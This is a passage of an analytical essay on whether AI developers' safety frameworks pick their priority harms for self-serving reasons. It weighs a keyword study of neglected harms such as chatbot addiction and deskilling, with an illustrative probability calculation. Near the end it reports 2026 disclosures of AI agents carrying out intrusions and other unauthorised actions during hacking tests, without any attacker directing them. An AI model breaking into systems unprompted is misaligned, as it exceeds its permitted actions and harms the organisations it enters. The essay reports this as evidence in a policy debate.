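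Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) make the complaint about content in *Brainrot*. They searched the documentation of seven families of American and Chinese models, and the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences, for keywords on different harms. Developers had given growing attention to cyber and CBRN risks over the previous two years, but little to addiction to chatbots or to deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health.

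Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, including companies' incentives and the industry's influence over academic research. The remedy for over-reliance is to use the product less, which benefits no company, whereas a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents loses a developer few customers. Together with Yew and Judge's argument, these reasons make a serious case that the lists favour future harms that outsiders cause and that developers can reduce without losing much business.

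But the evidence for this motive is weak. Chalkidis and Søgaard say their list of reasons relies heavily on their own perception, and a count of keywords does not measure how hard a company works on a problem. One of their reasons, the need to comply with the law, would make governments the source of companies' priorities. Chalkidis and Søgaard also found that developers have always paid attention to discrimination, which almost every safety framework leaves out. A harm missing from a company's framework may therefore appear elsewhere in its work. The motive also fails to explain why six frameworks include automated AI research, where the danger arises in the company's own laboratories and the remedy could slow its main business.

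A developer's motive for naming a domain should affect how much weight its list gets. Suppose a developer would name a convenient domain 90% of the time if it deserved priority and 60% of the time if it did not. Its entry then raises the chance that the domain deserves priority from 20% to only about 27%. If the domain is inconvenient, and the developer would name it 30% of the time if it deserved priority and 5% of the time if it did not, its entry raises the chance from 20% to 60%. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why a company's entry on its own research deserves more credit than its entry on terrorists.

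Defenders of the lists reply that a borrowed category can still be correct. If a drug company warns that its medicine damages the liver and a regulator copies the warning, the danger to patients is the same. The regulator's warning is weak evidence of that danger, but liver tests are strong evidence, whoever first suggested them.

For AI, the defenders' best evidence is the series of intrusions and other unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed in 2026. The first frameworks had relied on forecasts when they listed cyberattacks, but by 2026 people could see the danger without relying on a developer's list. The organisations whose systems the agents entered could also check the disclosures against their own records.

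The intrusions are much stronger evidence for the cyber and loss-of-control categories than any number of matching lists could be, but they are not evidence for the other categories. Eleven frameworks named biological weapons and ten named cyberattacks. Yet the best trial of AI help for novices in biology found no clear effect, while evidence on cyber grew quickly over the same period. The number of lists that named each danger did not predict this difference.

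The intrusions also do not show that the lists are complete. They happened during tests of hacking ability, which companies and officials were already examining. Nobody ran a comparable programme on dependence on chatbots, so the lack of equally dramatic evidence about it is not a reason to rank it lower.

The agents also broke in without any attacker telling them to. This behaviour is closer to SB 53's clause on cyberattacks by an AI acting alone than to most companies' cyber thresholds, although the reported breaches were far smaller than the catastrophes the law defines.
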